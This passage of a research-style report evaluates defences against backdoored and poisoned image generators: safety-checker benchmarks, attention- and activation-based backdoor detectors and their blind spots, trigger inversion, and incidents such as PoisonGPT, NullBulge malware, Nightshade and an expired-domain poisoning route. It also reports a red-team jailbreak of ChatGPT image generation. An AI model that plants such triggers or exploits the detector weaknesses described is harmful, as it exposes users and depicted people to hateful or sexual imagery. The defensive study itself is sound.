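| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.485 | 0.849 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.842 | 0.869 | 0.868 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.543 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.877 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.496 | 0.801 | 0.872 | 0.895 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.788 | 0.919 | 0.857 | 1.000 |

The team that tested SingGuard also built it, so its high scores warrant some caution. Every guard in the table scores lowest on *UnsafeBench*, the set that most resembles a generator's output because half of its images are AI-generated. The perfect score on the violence test suggests that the test is easy.

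The hateful-meme scores are higher than Q16's 0.533, and the paper's table contradicts its claim that memes are the hardest test for every model. But a guard could do well on these memes and still miss the caricature when a poisoned generator draws the Happy Merchant instead of a cat. The memes come from a Facebook collection in which the hateful meaning often depends on how the words and the picture fit together, and the generator needn't add any words. LlavaGuard's 0.659 is also slightly below the 0.667 that a program would score by flagging every meme in a set where half are hateful.

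GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored far below the 0.717 that the older GPT-4V had reached on the same benchmark. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be worse at recognising pictures, so the gap may come from the instructions, which differed between the two studies. GPT-4V's overall score was 0.61 when it was asked only whether a picture was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when the instructions defined what counted as unsafe. A service that uses such a model as a judge therefore has to test the model and the instructions together.

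*USD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what is happening in an image by building a scene graph, which lists the people and objects and how they relate to one another. A knife beside a loaf of bread gives a different graph from a knife in an attacker's hand. In three kinds of scene, USD's F1 score was on average 95.52% higher than that of earlier methods. F1 can't exceed 1, so this must be a relative gain, and the earlier methods must have averaged about 0.5 or less.

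The method can also remove the unsafe part of a picture and keep the rest. It removed 95% of the harmful content while preserving 76.34% of the image's consistency. This could work for images from a poisoned generator that adds something violent to an ordinary scene. It seems less suited to a caricature of one person, which is hateful because of how the figure is drawn rather than what it is doing.

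All these guards run after the generator has finished. *InGuard* (2026) describes newer methods that inspect the unfinished image and can stop generation early, which saves computation. It also notes that existing image classifiers target different kinds of content, so developers need to test or adapt them separately for gore.

### How many pictures would get through?

Suppose that a service uses a poisoned generator to draw a million pictures a day. One request in a thousand matches the poisoned prompt, and 80% of the resulting pictures are unsafe, which makes 800 unsafe pictures. Assume that all the others are safe. If the checker catches a share r of the unsafe pictures and wrongly blocks a share f of the safe ones, then

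unsafe pictures reaching users = 800 · (1 − r)

safe pictures blocked = 999,200 · f

The detection rates below come from *Unsafe Diffusion* and from Wu and colleagues' figure for memes, treated here as a detection rate. The *Unsafe Diffusion* results also imply that f was roughly 15% for Stable Diffusion's checker and 5% for the study's own classifier.

| Checker | Unsafe pictures caught | Unsafe pictures reaching users | Safe pictures blocked |
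|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0% | 800 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 52% | 384 | 150,000 |
| *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier | 78% | 176 | 50,000 |
| The same classifier, if the pictures are hateful memes | 44% | 446 | 50,000 |

The number of pictures wrongly blocked each day would probably be much lower than 50,000, which no service would accept. On everyday captions, the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier flagged only 0.27% of Stable Diffusion's pictures, and some of those flags were correct. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 2,700 pictures a day and correctly block 624, so four out of five blocked pictures would still be false alarms.

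Even a checker that misses some images could reveal the attack. With the classifier that catches 78%, about 62% of requests for the poisoned prompt would be blocked, compared with 0.27% of everyday requests. A service that counted blocks by prompt would have good reason to investigate. It would not see this difference if the checker couldn't recognise the picture, as happens when Stable Diffusion's checker is shown Pepe. The difference would also be harder to spot if the attacker had chosen a rare prompt.

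The table assumes that people give up when the checker blocks their picture. Suppose instead that they keep trying until a picture appears, and that each attempt is independent. With s as the share of the poisoned prompt's pictures that are unsafe, the chance that the first picture to get through is unsafe is

s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)]

ignoring false alarms. With s at 80% and r at 78%, this is 47%, so about 470 of the 1,000 users would see an unsafe picture instead of 176. If the poisoned prompt always gave an unsafe picture, every one of them would eventually see one. A service could limit this by refusing further attempts at a prompt after several blocks.

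Safety checkers don't protect people who run the generator without one. Many people run Stable Diffusion on their own computers, where the checker is a separate part that they or the software's supplier can leave out. If 30% of the million pictures came from such copies, 240 unsafe pictures would reach users unchecked, and the classifier would let through about 123 more from the other 70%, assuming no repeat attempts. Replacing the classifier with a perfect checker would stop those 123, but the 240 would still reach users.

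## Tests of backdoor detectors: attention patterns, activations and trigger inversion

A backdoor detector looks for signs that a planted trigger is controlling the generator's output, whereas a safety checker can block an unsafe picture whatever caused it. In principle, the detector needs no list of forbidden content, so it might stop a hateful meme that no safety checker would flag.

Most of these detectors check one prompt at a time, while the generator is processing it, so they are more useful to a service that runs a generator than to a hub that audits uploaded files.

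### When one word takes over

In an ordinary prompt, each word's cross-attention map usually covers the part of the picture that the word describes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *T2IShield* that a trigger makes all the words' maps look alike. They argue that this happens because the trigger has to suppress the rest of the prompt to force its own picture.

Their simpler test averages each word's map Mᵢ over the denoising steps and computes

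F = mean of ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖ over all the words

where M̄ is the average map. If F falls below a threshold, the maps have nearly merged and T2IShield flags the prompt. A finer test uses the covariance of the maps, which captures how they vary together, and trains a classifier on it. Both tests need access to the model's internals. The team also fitted them to 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 prompts with known triggers, which a real defender wouldn't have.

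T2IShield reached an F1 score of 88.9% on two attacks: Struppek and colleagues' attack on the text encoder, and VillanDiffusion, which trains an adapter to return one fixed picture when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Both replace the whole picture, so the attention maps should merge most clearly in these cases. The triggered prompts used for fitting came from the same two attacks, so the score is little evidence of how well T2IShield detects unfamiliar ones.

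T2IShield can also find the trigger. It splits a flagged prompt in two, generates a picture from each half, and keeps the half whose picture still resembles the one from the full prompt. Repeating this narrows the prompt down to the trigger, with an F1 score of 86.4%. If neither half reproduces the picture, it treats the flag as a false alarm. It then edits the model's weights so that the trigger no longer has any meaning. T2IShield reports that this disabled 99% of the poisoned prompts.

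Grebe and colleagues tested T2IShield on the backdoor that had best survived concept erasure, with a celebrity as the target and a random string as the trigger. Its AUROC was about 90%, meaning that it gives a random triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a random clean one about nine times in ten. Guessing would give 50%.

A detector with an AUC of 90% can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the triggered prompts also flags about 30% of the clean ones.

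*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later method, DAA, which examines how attention maps change from step to step. The text encoder adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and the marker's vector summarises the whole text. With a clean prompt, attention to this marker usually changes faster than attention to the other words as the model fills in details, but it changes more slowly when the prompt contains a trigger. DAA's average AUC over five attacks was 87.67%, compared with 79.99% for the best earlier method. Attackers have since designed backdoors that leave weaker traces, and most detectors do worse against them.

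### Turning the attention up and down

In April 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturbed the attention on purpose instead of only watching it. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ:

R(λ) = softmax(λ · QKᵀ/√d) · V

At λ = 1 this is the normal calculation. A larger λ concentrates the attention on the best-matching words, and a smaller one spreads it more evenly. SET tries five factors between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps and records how far each one moves the layer's output:

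D(λ) = mean squared difference between R(λ) and R(1)

The values of D from several layers and steps together form a profile of the prompt. SET runs 1,000 clean prompts through the suspect model to learn what normal profiles look like, then flags any prompt whose profile is too far from their centre. It needs the model's weights but no examples of triggers, which is a much more realistic requirement than T2IShield's.

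The team also offers a theorem. Close to λ = 1,

D(λ) ≈ Γ · (λ − 1)²

so SET can tell the two kinds of prompt apart if Γ differs between them. For two words with attention shares p₁ and p₂, scores a and b, and single-number values v₁ and v₂,

Γ = [p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)]²

A backdoor that changes a word's score or value will usually change Γ. But the theorem assumes, without proof, that clean and triggered prompts have different average Γ. It also holds only near λ = 1, which is far from factors such as 0.2 and 20.

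The evidence for SET is therefore experimental. Its average AUC was 95.1% over five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best of the methods compared, but small changes to its settings sharply reduce it. With 800 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the AUC is 61.8%, and with 1,200 it is 44.5%, which is worse than guessing. Using three denoising steps instead of five gives 42.0%, and seven gives 68.3%. Extra clean data shouldn't make a sound detector so much worse. The most likely explanation is that the chosen settings happen to suit the attacks in the test, and a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose settings to suit it.

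### Masked words and learned trajectories

NaviT2I, a 2025 method described by Li and colleagues, measures activations, the numbers that the network's internal units produce. It masks each word of the prompt separately and records how much the activations change early in generation. It then adjusts for how much the masking changes the prompt's meaning, since removing "dog" from a prompt about a dog should change the activations. A word is suspect if masking it changes them more than the change in meaning would explain. The method sets its threshold using clean prompts and needs access to the network's internals.

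Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, took a broader approach in September. Their detector, NDDL, summarises each denoising step as a list of numbers r. These describe how concentrated the attention is, how large and how detailed the unfinished picture is, and the same sort of thing for the predicted noise. A small network G, trained only on clean prompts that the suspect model has processed, predicts the next summary:

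r̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ + G(rₜ, t)

If a trigger changes the usual course of generation, the prediction should be less accurate. NDDL averages the squared prediction error over short runs of steps and flags the prompt if the highest average is well above the usual level for clean prompts.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL was between 96.8% and 99% accurate on five attacks, including EvilEdit with the trigger "beautiful cat" and MasqLoRA with the trigger "cool car". Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts. The study doesn't list false alarms separately, but at 99% accuracy, NDDL could have flagged at most 2% of the clean prompts.

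It is also one of the few detectors with results on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. That model has no separate cross-attention, so the team measured its joint attention instead. Accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I and 42.2% for UFID, which uses only the finished images. The test included only Struppek and colleagues' attack on the text encoder. With 91.2% accuracy, the detector could still have raised false alarms on up to 17.6% of clean prompts.

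NDDL combines three signals that are surprisingly weak on their own. Against BadT2I, Zhai and colleagues' attack, attention alone gave an AUC of 62.3%, the unfinished image 59.5% and the predicted noise 62.9%, while all three together gave 99.2%. The method worked best on the middle third of the denoising steps, whereas SET and NaviT2I use the early ones, so researchers apparently don't yet agree on when during denoising a backdoor becomes detectable.

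NDDL finds the trigger by replacing each word with fillers such as "the" or "of" and checking whether the error drops. It recovered one-word triggers exactly in 98.8% of cases and whole-sentence triggers in 89.2%.

### Judging by the pictures alone

UFID needs only the generated pictures, so it can be used by someone who reaches a generator through a website and can't see its attention maps. It alters the prompt slightly several times, generates a picture from each version, and measures how alike the results are. A trigger that always returns the same picture stands out because the changes to the prompt make no difference. But if the backdoor only swaps a dog for a cat, the scenes vary as much as usual and UFID has little evidence of a backdoor.

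*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) instead compared the picture with the prompt, such as a request for a dog under an umbrella.

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, here a dog and an umbrella.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times over, and the program keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists.
3. The program compares the two lists. If the picture shows a cat and an umbrella, the extra cat and the missing dog are both suspicious.
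4. It removes correctly drawn objects, such as the umbrella, from the prompt, generates several new pictures, and asks the vision-language model whether each one contains a cat and a dog.
5. If the same discrepancy persists in nearly every picture, the program flags the prompt.

Similar checks look for added patches and changed styles. The fourth step is essential because ordinary pictures also contain trees that were not in the prompt. Without this step, BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts. Almost every request would therefore need about five extra pictures, which requires a lot of computation.

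The team tested eight combinations of attack and target on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each detector caught and the share of clean prompts it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Caught, average | False alarms, average | Caught, EvilEdit | False alarms, EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 43.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 84.8% | 9.3% | 62.0% | 18.0% |
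| UFID | 79.6% | 48.8% | 66.7% | 37.9% |
| BlackMirror | 95.4% | 15.1% | 85.7% | 10.3% |

T2IShield flagged clean prompts slightly more often than triggered ones, although its designers had reported an F1 score of 88.9%. BlackMirror detected the most triggered prompts. Its false alarm rate for object swaps reached 14.3% in the paper's table, although the text says "below 5%". BlackMirror's false alarm rates appear to be based on only 25 to 32 clean prompts per attack, so they are imprecise.

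Even the better false-alarm rates are too high for routine use. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, a service with a million prompts a day would get about 950 correct alarms and 150,000 false ones from BlackMirror, and about 850 correct and 93,000 false from NaviT2I. The service could use either detector to select prompts for further checks, but it could hardly refuse every flagged request.

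### The same detectors under different tests

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* tested most of these detectors against the same attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table below shows AUCs, so a value near 50% is no better than guessing. For DAA, which has two versions, it shows the one with the better average.

| Detector | Struppek and colleagues | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
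| T2IShield, simple test | 99.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 36.3% |
| T2IShield, covariance test | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| DAA | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 76.6% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 70.8% |
| UFID | 37.4% | 99.9% | 28.7% | 49.0% |
| SET | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 83.4% |

UFID detects the fixed picture almost perfectly but fails elsewhere, as its design suggests. Every other detector does worst on EvilEdit, whose trigger was the ordinary phrase "beautiful cat".

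*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* tested the same phrase and got very different results. NaviT2I was 94.8% accurate, compared with 61.2% in the SET study, and T2IShield was 85.3% accurate, compared with 42.4% for its simple test and 49.7% for its covariance test in the SET study. The two studies nearly agree about NaviT2I on Struppek and colleagues' attack (88.0% and 88.2%), so one team running the detector badly wouldn't fully explain the disagreement. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different prompts, but it is hard to see why that would matter so much for one attack and not the other.

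Accuracy is a safer measure than AUC here because, in the NDDL study's main comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, every AUC is within about a point of the accuracy. AUC is normally several points higher, since it doesn't depend on choosing a good threshold. These AUCs may have been calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of full scores.

*BackdoorDM*, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, is a useful check because the team wasn't promoting its own detector. It includes T2IShield's repair step and a simple defence that replaces words in the prompt with synonyms to break up a possible trigger, but not UFID, NaviT2I or the 2026 methods. The backdoors made Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate cats instead of dogs, and GPT-4o judged the images.

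| Attack | Success before | After T2IShield's repair | After synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | 96.8% | 0% | 100% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 0% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 0% | 45.0% |

The zero attack success rates reported for T2IShield are not evidence that its repair works, because accuracy on ordinary prompts also fell to zero, from about 84%. Either the repair destroyed the generator or there was an error in the test or the printing. Replacing words with synonyms helped against the two backdoors triggered by words. The other two are triggered by odd characters, which synonym replacement leaves in place, but that doesn't explain why BadT2I succeeded twice as often afterwards.

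Lin and colleagues also plotted the attention maps. With VillanDiffusion the maps merged, as T2IShield's designers had found. With EvilEdit they stayed distinct, presumably because swapping one animal for another doesn't change how the rest of the prompt works. This fits T2IShield's poor scores on EvilEdit in two of the three comparisons.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works on the model itself, before anyone has used the trigger. Its main successes are on small generators that take no prompt and turn random noise directly into a picture. An attacker trains such a model to produce one fixed picture whenever the starting noise ε contains a pattern δ, such as a grey box:

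ε + δ → the attacker's picture

The trigger pattern shifts the average of the noise, and the model has to carry that shift through its denoising steps. Lin and colleagues describe Elijah as searching for a pattern that sustains such a shift. It then checks whether the model has a backdoor and retrains it to respond normally to the pattern. TERD first estimates the pattern from random noise, then refines the estimate by running several denoising steps. It tests both models and individual inputs by measuring how much noise containing the reconstructed pattern differs from ordinary noise.

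In *BackdoorDM*, TERD caught every triggered input and passed every clean one for three attacks. Elijah's repair was less reliable. The benchmark measured it by the average squared difference between the model's output and the attacker's target image, which should rise if the repair works. The difference rose from 0.02 to 0.36 for one attack, from 0.03 to 0.16 for another, and only from 0.07 to 0.11 for a third. It didn't change for a fourth. For the third attack, the repair also worsened FID by 11.65 points.

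Trigger words are harder to reconstruct than trigger noise patterns. A noise pattern is a grid of numbers, so a program can adjust it slightly, check whether the result improves, and continue in that direction. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts. A program could adjust a word's vector instead, but it might end up with a vector that no text produces. Trying every phrase isn't feasible either, because CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows about 2.4 billion pairs, and the trigger could be a whole sentence.

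Abnormal behavior is also harder to define for text triggers, because every word in a prompt is supposed to change the picture. In a generator without prompts, noise containing a pattern should still give varied pictures, so a pattern that always gives the same picture is suspicious. In a text-to-image model, a search for text that reliably produces a zebra will find the word "zebra" long before it finds a backdoor trigger such as "beautiful cat".

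### When the trigger is just "cat"

Almost all of these methods look for something in the prompt that behaves unlike an ordinary word. Wu and colleagues' poisoned model draws a hateful meme for "a photo of a cat", where "cat" is the word that should dominate the prompt anyway. None of the detector studies included this attack. The nearest case is EvilEdit's "beautiful cat", but "cat" alone still produces a cat in that model, so a detector could pick up the difference between the phrase and its parts.

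Even that test is less informative than it looks, because a detector that only recognised prompts about cats would have scored very well on EvilEdit. For that attack, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* drew its clean prompts at random from everyday captions and made its triggered prompts from captions that mention cats.

T2IShield would probably miss the poisoned "cat" in a longer prompt. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned word "bird" still controlled its own region of the picture, a pattern T2IShield classifies as normal. A meme that filled the whole picture might make the words' attention maps look alike, but "a photo of a cat" has only two words with much meaning, leaving little to compare. DAA's signal might be stronger, though the explanation for it also assumes that a trigger draws attention away from the rest of the prompt.

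NaviT2I has a similar difficulty. Masking "cat" in "a photo of a cat" changes nearly everything even in a clean model, and the method is designed to allow for that. It would flag the word only if the meme changed the activations much more than a real cat does.

SET and NDDL learn what is normal from the suspect model, using prompts that the defender believes to be harmless. If many of those prompts mention cats, the poisoned response becomes part of the norm. A few cat prompts among 1,000 would have less influence, and the detector might then flag later ones as unusual. Both methods therefore have some chance of detecting the attack, but it depends on which prompts the defender chooses without knowing the trigger word. Running the same prompts through a trusted copy of the original model would avoid this problem, provided that fine-tuning hadn't also changed the model's normal responses.

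UFID, which did worst in the comparison above, might do rather well against Wu and colleagues' attack, because it looks for images that are very similar to each other. They trained on close variants of a single meme, and their model produced much the same picture for "an image of a cat" as for "a photo of a cat". UFID would be much less useful if the poisoned word produced varied pornography.

BlackMirror suits this case best because it compares the prompt with the image, regardless of which word is responsible for a mismatch. If a user asks for a cat and keeps getting a cartoon man, it can flag both the missing cat and the unrequested man. It might miss a half-transformed cat that still has ears and whiskers. It might also miss a nude woman generated from "a woman on a beach", since the woman and the beach are both present and BlackMirror checks for objects, patches and styles, not missing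 clothes. A safety checker would be better suited to detecting that image.

Trigger inversion has no unusual trigger to reconstruct. At best, a search for text that produces the meme would return the word "cat". That would be very useful, but the defender would already have to suspect that meme to run this search.

Comparing a suspect model's weights with those of a clean copy doesn't require knowing the trigger. Grebe and colleagues did this with WeightWatcher and found that their cross-attention backdoor left strong traces, while the backdoors in the text encoder and across the whole denoiser were harder to spot. But harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference alone doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. If the trigger is an everyday word, it may be simpler to run many common prompts through both the suspect model and its original, starting from the same noise, and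 inspect the pictures that differ most. At ten pictures per prompt, testing 5,000 common words would take 50,000 pictures from each model, which is feasible for a company but probably too many for an individual user.

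## Incident reports, and who would do this

Researchers have tested backdoor detectors only on backdoors that researchers planted. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe someone deliberately poisoning an image generator so that unsuspecting users received explicit or disturbing pictures.

A lack of real attacks is normal in this field. In slides for a 2023 talk on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and almost no real attacks.

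### How much the absence means

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked for real cases of one kind of attack, in which someone buys expired domains on a dataset's list of links. They searched for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had also changed.

A visual comparison of the images in Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million, found one domain with a new owner, who was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed at least slightly by August 2022. The team inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

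This work was careful but narrow. It doesn't cover the years since, or attackers who owned a website from the start. It also doesn't cover poisoned checkpoints and adapters, for which nobody seems to have run a comparable search. Such a search would be a huge job. Chen, Li and colleagues cite a figure of 868,069 adapters trained on Civitai per month.

Victims might not recognise an attack either. *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (The News International, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the British security firm Mindgard got sexual and violent pictures from ChatGPT by making small changes to a prompt. The firm's founder called the instruction completely innocent, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). Mindgard specialises in getting around safeguards and chose its wording accordingly,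 so this was closer to a jailbreak than an accident. Neither account mentions poisoning, but anyone who got such a picture from a poisoned model would have good reason to blame ordinary bad training.

The absence of reports is decent evidence that nobody has put a backdoor with an everyday trigger into a very popular model. If requests for cats had produced hateful cartoons, for example, thousands of people would have seen them and complained. The absence of reports is only weak evidence about obscure adapters, or about prompts that only a small community would type.

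### Malware disguised as an art tool

In the closest real attack on people who use image generators, discovered in 2024, an extension for ComfyUI stole users' login details but didn't alter their images. ComfyUI is a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, and users add features to it by installing code written by strangers. The extension, ComfyUI_LLMVISION, connected the interface to GPT-4 and Claude 3. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*, the hackers called themselves NullBulge and said that AI art harms the creative industry.

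The security company SentinelOne was sceptical of that motive in *NullBulge*. NullBulge had sold stolen data and OpenAI access keys on criminal forums, and had also spread ransomware. The extension installed fake versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's software libraries, which collected passwords saved in web browsers.

The "group" was apparently one man. *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a 25-year-old Californian who posted a program that supposedly made AI art. It gave him access to the computers of at least three people, one of whom worked for Disney. He downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of Disney's internal messages, posed as a member of a Russia-based group called NullBulge, and threatened to leak the data. He published it when the employee didn't reply. Prosecutors didn't name the program, so it may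 not have been the ComfyUI extension. A judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison on 15 May 2026, according to Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026).

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists SentinelOne's account under a title that describes the malware as "AI-Powered", although AI was only the bait. The hacker could run code on the computers of people who wanted to make AI art, so he could presumably have replaced their checkpoints with poisoned ones, but he stole passwords instead.

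Other criminals have made similar choices. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes a campaign against ComfyUI servers that their owners had left open to the internet. More than 1,000 such servers were visible. The attackers used the servers they took over to mine cryptocurrency and relay traffic.

### PoisonGPT, and a missing letter

The best-known poisoned model on a public hub generates text, and its makers disclosed the poisoning themselves. For *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Their method rewrites a single fact in the weights, much as EvilEdit redirects a single phrase in an image generator. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face as the work of "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made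 the original.

On a standard test of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%, but such a test would hardly detect a false claim about the moon.

Wu and colleagues cite PoisonGPT as "a real-world incident", which overstates what happened. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the model. The model's page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, and Huynh thought the people who downloaded the model knew about the backdoor. His company, Mithril Security, was also advertising a product for proving where a model came from. The demonstration is good evidence that a poisoned model could get onto a major hub, but there is no sign that it fooled anyone.

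### Nightshade as protest

Artists have the clearest record of wanting to poison image generators. Ben Zhao, who led Shan and colleagues' Nightshade project, reported more than 250,000 downloads of the tool in its first five days. He told Scientific American that the aim is to make training on unlicensed pictures slower and more expensive, so that companies would rather pay for the rights.

One artist told the magazine that she runs every new piece through Nightshade and then through Glaze, a companion tool that protects an artist's style. A single image can take hours. Researchers found significant weaknesses in both tools, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

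The download count shows that a great many people were willing to try poisoning a model, but not how many treated pictures artists published, how many of those a developer collected, or whether they damaged a generator. The artists' quarrel is with developers, though. If Nightshade worked as intended, someone who asked for a dog might get a cat, which would be annoying but not obscene.

### What $60 buys

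Artists who use Nightshade have to wait for a developer to collect their pictures. Buying expired domains is more direct, because the dataset already links to images on them. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000, for $60 a year.

They also checked whether anyone still downloads these old lists. They bought six domains from each of ten datasets, returned an error message to every visitor, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

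This is strong evidence that a stranger can get pictures into a training set, but weaker evidence that they can corrupt a common prompt. If 0.1% of captions mention dogs, as Shan and colleagues found in another web dataset, a random 41,000 images would include about 41 dogs. Reaching Nightshade's 2% of dog images would take about 8,000. Expired domains held only 0.71% of LAION-400M, so even someone who controlled all of them would fall short for most subjects. An attacker could do better by choosing domains by their captions, especially if one defunct website had supplied most of the pictures of a rare subject.

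The attacker can't change the captions, so a developer may notice that the new pictures don't match them. *The Alignment Illusion* points out that such mismatched pictures are easier to detect and filter out. But LAION's unsafe scores describe the original pictures, so a developer who relied on those scores without checking the downloads could let in a pornographic replacement.

Dataset maintainers have since made this harder. Six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B, now come with a cryptographic hash of each image. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. LAION says it computed its hashes in March 2023 because of their study, and it later used the same hashes to find links to abuse imagery.

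Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would discard the other 1.8 million, though most had presumably just changed size or format. Hashes also can't reveal a swap made before they were computed, which leaves LAION-5B unprotected for roughly its first year. Three large datasets published after the first version of the study still had no hashes.

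*Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a simpler approach, in which the dataset's maintainers store the pictures themselves so that nobody else can replace them. They can do this because the pictures are understood to be out of copyright, unlike most pictures on the web.

### Who would gain from it

There is no known culprit to study, so any account of motives is partly guesswork. The table lists what each kind of attacker might want and an easier way to get it.

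| Attacker | Motive | Access needed | Likely gain | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate group | Insulting a community | A hub account, or a role in supplying a service | Some members of the community see the picture | Posting or sending the picture directly |
| Prankster | Amusement | A hub account | Complaints and screenshots | Giving a pornographic adapter a harmless description |
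| Competitor | Embarrassing a rival | The rival's data, staff or contractors | Bad press for the rival | Testing the rival's product and publishing the worst results |
| Protesting artist | Payment, or an end to unlicensed training | Their own published pictures | Higher costs for developers | Lawsuits and public campaigns |
| Extortionist | Money | A model that a company depends on | A ransom, if the company has no clean copy | Stealing data or encrypting files |
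| Insider | A grievance or a bribe | Already has it | Damage that is hard to trace | Leaking files, or changing the program code |
| State | Influence or spying | Money and skilled staff | Little from shocking pictures | Fake accounts, or attacks on more useful software |

Wu and colleagues had hate groups in mind as the attackers, and such groups could obtain the twenty pictures and the graphics card needed. Reaching the right people is harder. Suppose that 1,000 people load a poisoned adapter and make 200 pictures each, and that one request in 10,000 mentions a kippah. That gives 20 hateful pictures, some of them shown to people who aren't Jewish and may not understand the insult. At the same rate, a service that used the poisoned model to make a million pictures a day would produce 100 hateful ones daily. The attack starts to look worthwhile only if the group can get its model into such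 a service.

An insider, such as an employee or a fine-tuning contractor, has the access that Wu and colleagues' experiments assume, and could choose the prompt, hide the damage and leave before anyone noticed. This seems the most credible way for such an attack to succeed, though few people would have both the access and the desire to carry out an attack, and the company would know whom to question.

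Pranksters risk the least, but they usually want to see a reaction, and they won't see one from a poisoned file unless a victim complains in public. The mislabelled adapter is a more realistic worry, and it takes no skill. It may well have happened already without anyone calling it poisoning.

Artists have a good reason not to plant obscene pictures, since they would lose public sympathy. That may not deter every protester. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make chatbots useless, and warns of collateral damage.

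Poisoning a model is a poor way to extort money from a company, because a company that keeps an earlier copy of the model can go back to it. A company can't take back leaked files, though, and NullBulge's threats were about stolen messages.

States and well-organised criminals also have better uses for a poisoned model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. An attacker who can do that to a software company gains little by making an image generator produce disgusting pictures. A competitor would take a serious legal risk for a result it might get honestly from a few days of testing, as the ChatGPT story shows.

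### If anyone can run an open model

Anyone who wants explicit pictures can run an open model, so a sceptic would call the whole threat far-fetched. Poisoning is useful only to an attacker who wants to hurt the user or the service, except when a secret trigger is used to get explicit pictures from a website that has erased nudity from its model.

That is right about most people who want explicit pictures, and it probably explains much of the lack of incidents. But the point of harassment is to hurt the user. A Jewish user who gets an antisemitic caricature from a stranger online can block the stranger. If a tool they pay for produces one in response to an ordinary request, they may reasonably wonder whether the company holds that view of them, and the tool may do it again without any more work by the attacker.

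The sceptic also overlooks the person depicted. A backdoor could tie someone's name to nudity, so that anyone who asked for a portrait of them would get a sexual image. The victim might never have used an image generator. Here too, a harasser could more easily make such pictures with an ordinary adapter and send them out. A private person's name would also rarely come up in other people's prompts, though a backdoor targeting a politician or an actor would reach more people.

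Harming a company's reputation is a more plausible motive. A single screenshot of a disturbing image proves little, because whoever posted it could have faked it or worked hard to get it. A poisoned model produces the same kind of image for any journalist who types the prompt, and the company can't dismiss that as misuse. However, the attack does harm only once people discover it, and a company that knows the prompt can block it within hours and restore an older model. A large service would probably survive that, but a start-up that sells to schools might not.
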